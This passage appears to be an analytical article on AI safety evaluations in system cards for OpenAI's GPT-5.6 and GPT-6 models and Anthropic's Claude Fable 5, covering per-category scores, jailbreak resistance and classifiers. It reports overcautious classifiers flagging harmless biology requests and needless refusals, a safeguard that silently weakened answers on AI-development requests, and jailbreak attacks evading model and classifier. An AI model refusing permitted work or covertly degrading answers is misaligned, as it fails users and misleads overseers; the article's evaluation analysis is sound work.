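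OpenAI tested the two new models for statistically significant differences only with the June update. Sol's scores were significantly lower for gore and sexual content but did not differ significantly in the other six categories. Luna differed significantly only in gore, where it scored 3.8 points higher. OpenAI gives no such tests for the May and June updates, so it is unclear how many of the smaller changes in those months were due to chance.

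Some of the test sets appear to be small. Every extremism score in the card matches a whole number of safe answers out of 53, and every hate score matches a whole number out of 57. If those are the sizes of the sets, the 3.7-point drop in Sol's extremism score comes from two answers, and the score has a margin of error of about 8 points. A model could become noticeably less safe in such a category without the change being statistically significant.

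Sol's weakness in these two categories extends beyond deliberately hard prompts. According to *gpt 5 6 the system card*, a commentary on an earlier GPT-5.6 card, Sol was about as safe as GPT-5.5 or slightly safer on real traffic, except that it produced more sexual content and gore.

### When two tests of one category disagree

For self-harm, Sol and the June update scored nearly the same on the Production Benchmarks, at 93.4% and 93.7%. But OpenAI also tests models in long conversations with a simulated user who tries to draw out a bad response, and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy. On this test, the self-harm score rose from 83.9% for GPT-5.5 Instant to 96.7% after the June update, then fell to 90.1% for Sol, a statistically significant decline.

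OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model with real users, and it is still investigating why this differs from the results with simulated users. The simulated users may be more persistent than most real ones. Harmful conversations of this kind may also be too rare for a short trial to detect a change in their frequency.

The same card includes separate tests with stricter standards for users under 18. Sol scored 97.1% on sexual content, compared with 96.2% for the June update, so the drop on the general test did not appear on this one. OpenAI trains its models on additional safety data for teenagers. The prompts differ, so the scores on the two tests aren't comparable, but Sol can evidently refuse sexual content in some contexts much more reliably than one would expect from its general score.

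### Why the causes remain unknown

Sol is a new model rather than a third update of GPT-5.5 Instant, so OpenAI had to train it for safety again. It lost part of the May improvement, possibly because the examples behind that improvement made up a smaller share of the new training data. Training that made the model more helpful may also have weakened its refusals, as happened along the trade-off line in Plaut's experiments. Sol was more useful in some areas. It scored 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, a test based on how clinicians use chatbots, compared with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant.

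A deliberate relaxation of the rules is a less likely explanation, because the grading model applies OpenAI's policy and should count newly permitted content as safe. Luna, released the same day, scored 97.4% on sexual content, and a rule change that affected both models in the same way would not explain why only Sol got worse.

Only OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations. The card describes the training data only in general terms, as a filtered mixture of public, licensed and user-provided material. It doesn't give the number of safety examples per category, the KL penalty or results for a version trained without a particular change. Successive releases also differ in many ways. A controlled pair of models, like the one OpenAI used to study safe completions, would show what a single change did to each category.

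The Production Benchmarks also include no harmless prompts, so they can't show whether needless refusals contributed to the May improvement in the sexual content category, or whether Sol lost points because it refused less in general.

### Joint gains in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a Pareto improvement in safety and helpfulness over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add needless, judgmental caveats. On the Production Benchmarks, Astra was at least as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the card, gore was the only category where scores still left much room for improvement.

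A model can improve overall in this way and still have a trade-off in one category. For biology, OpenAI publishes separate scores for severe, dual-use and harmless prompts.

| Biology prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Luna (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe answers | 95.8 | 94.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Dual-use: safe answers | 92.6 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 96.2 |
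| Harmless: no needless refusal | 91.7 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |

Astra did better than GPT-5.5 Thinking on all three measures. It was also safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it refused 2.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that followed later in September, refused 3.6% and 4.2%. In biology, then, the step from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 traded some helpfulness for safety. The trade may be worthwhile, since unsafe answers to severe prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, but biologists got slightly more needless refusals from a model that refused less overall.

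In cybersecurity, by contrast, the safety score on conversations from ordinary chat use fell from 98.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.0% for Astra and 95.7% for GPT-6 Sol.

The order of the categories also changed when OpenAI tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Luna (%) |
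|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

Cybersecurity was GPT-5.6 Sol's strongest category and Astra's weakest. Astra's 95% interval was 88.4% to 94.4% for cybersecurity and 96.8% to 99.5% for severe biology prompts. These intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

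The large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol call for the same caution as the mental health scores, because the attacking models were instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. To test whether the robustness extends to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. OpenAI also notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may come from the model refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

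These scores go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 and published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for updated versions of both, on October 7.

### Regressions in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a similar pattern of stable overall performance with declines in some areas. The two models performed much like earlier ones on prompts covered by the company's usage policy, and they refused very few harmless requests. But Anthropic found some regressions in how they responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in some areas of child safety.

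Low over-refusal alongside weaker handling of self-harm is consistent with a trade-off but isn't good evidence of one, because the decline affected particular categories and Anthropic describes performance in general as similar to before. A response to someone in distress can also fail without being too compliant, for instance by being cold or missing a warning sign, and more refusals wouldn't fix that.

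Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation on that website. Updating the prompt is much quicker than retraining and can address one topic at a time. But developers who build products on the model write their own system prompts, so their users may not benefit from the fix.

OpenAI also added a system-level safeguard to make up for Sol's lower score on sexual content. The safeguard works outside the model and is meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. In both cases, a category gap can remain in the model while most users no longer see it.

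### Classifiers for biology and cybersecurity

Companies add permanent safeguards for a few kinds of harm. These are usually classifiers, separate models that check requests or answers and block or redirect those flagged as dangerous. Biology and cybersecurity are the main areas, partly because a single failure there could do far more damage than letting through a gory story. OpenAI rates models "High" in biology if they could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It rates Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity because the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released by then.

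The jailbreak results show another reason to use a classifier. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of the attacks in the high-risk biology set, so OpenAI could not have relied on the model's own refusals. With a classifier in place, an attack has to get past two systems. For example, if 3% of attacks get past the model, 5% get past the classifier, and the two fail independently, only 0.15% get past both. In practice, the same disguise may get an attack past both, which would weaken the combined protection.

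A classifier also avoids two problems with safety training. Extra safety training on biology can make a model refuse more in other areas, and later training can undo its effects. A developer can tighten a biology classifier without changing how the model answers questions about sexual health, and can keep using the classifier when the model changes.

A classifier that looks for dangerous requests on one subject produces many false positives when such requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and the classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. Because the classifier looks for signs of one subject, many of the harmless requests it flags will come from people who work in that field.

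Claude Fable 5 has classifiers for both areas. When one flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic considers a far better experience than a refusal. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* cites early figures from Anthropic that more than 95% of sessions involve no such switch. It also says the classifiers seem quite sensitive, based on examples users had posted online. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*.

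Such complaints can't show how often the classifiers are wrong, but they are compatible with Anthropic's figure. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sessions concern biology and the classifiers interrupt 18 of them, along with 22 of the other 980. The overall rate is then 4%, but users lose access to the newer model in 90% of biology sessions. An average over all sessions hides this, just as a mean safety score hides a weak harm category. The 5% figure also includes correct flags, so it isn't a false-positive rate. For that, Anthropic would have to report the share of harmless requests that the classifiers flag in each field.

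Users can at least notice these switches. Anthropic initially also had a safeguard that made Fable 5's answers less effective, without telling the user, when a request sought help developing advanced language models. After protests, the company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". The blogger Simon Willison quotes its announcement that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as they already did for biology and cybersecurity. A hidden safeguard also complicates measurement, because a deliberately weakened answer contains no refusal to count.

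Some companies reduce the burden of refusals on specialists by checking who is asking. Under OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity professionals, approved users get fewer refusals for authorized defensive work, and a similar programme supports advanced biological research. OpenAI has also trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The same question can therefore get different answers depending on the user, so a single over-refusal rate no longer describes any particular user's experience.

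Classifiers can also hide a gap in the underlying model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, with and without OpenAI's biological classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests for help evading biosecurity screening. The model refused every request with all safeguards on, but an early variant rarely refused with the classifiers off, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra in the same setup.

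SecureBio reported this on October 30 and had received updated versions by November 6. The new variant without classifiers refused every request on the benchmark. SecureBio describes the variants it tested as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so OpenAI may have closed the gap with new instructions or settings instead of more training. Outside testers found the weakness only because OpenAI gave them access to the model without its classifiers.
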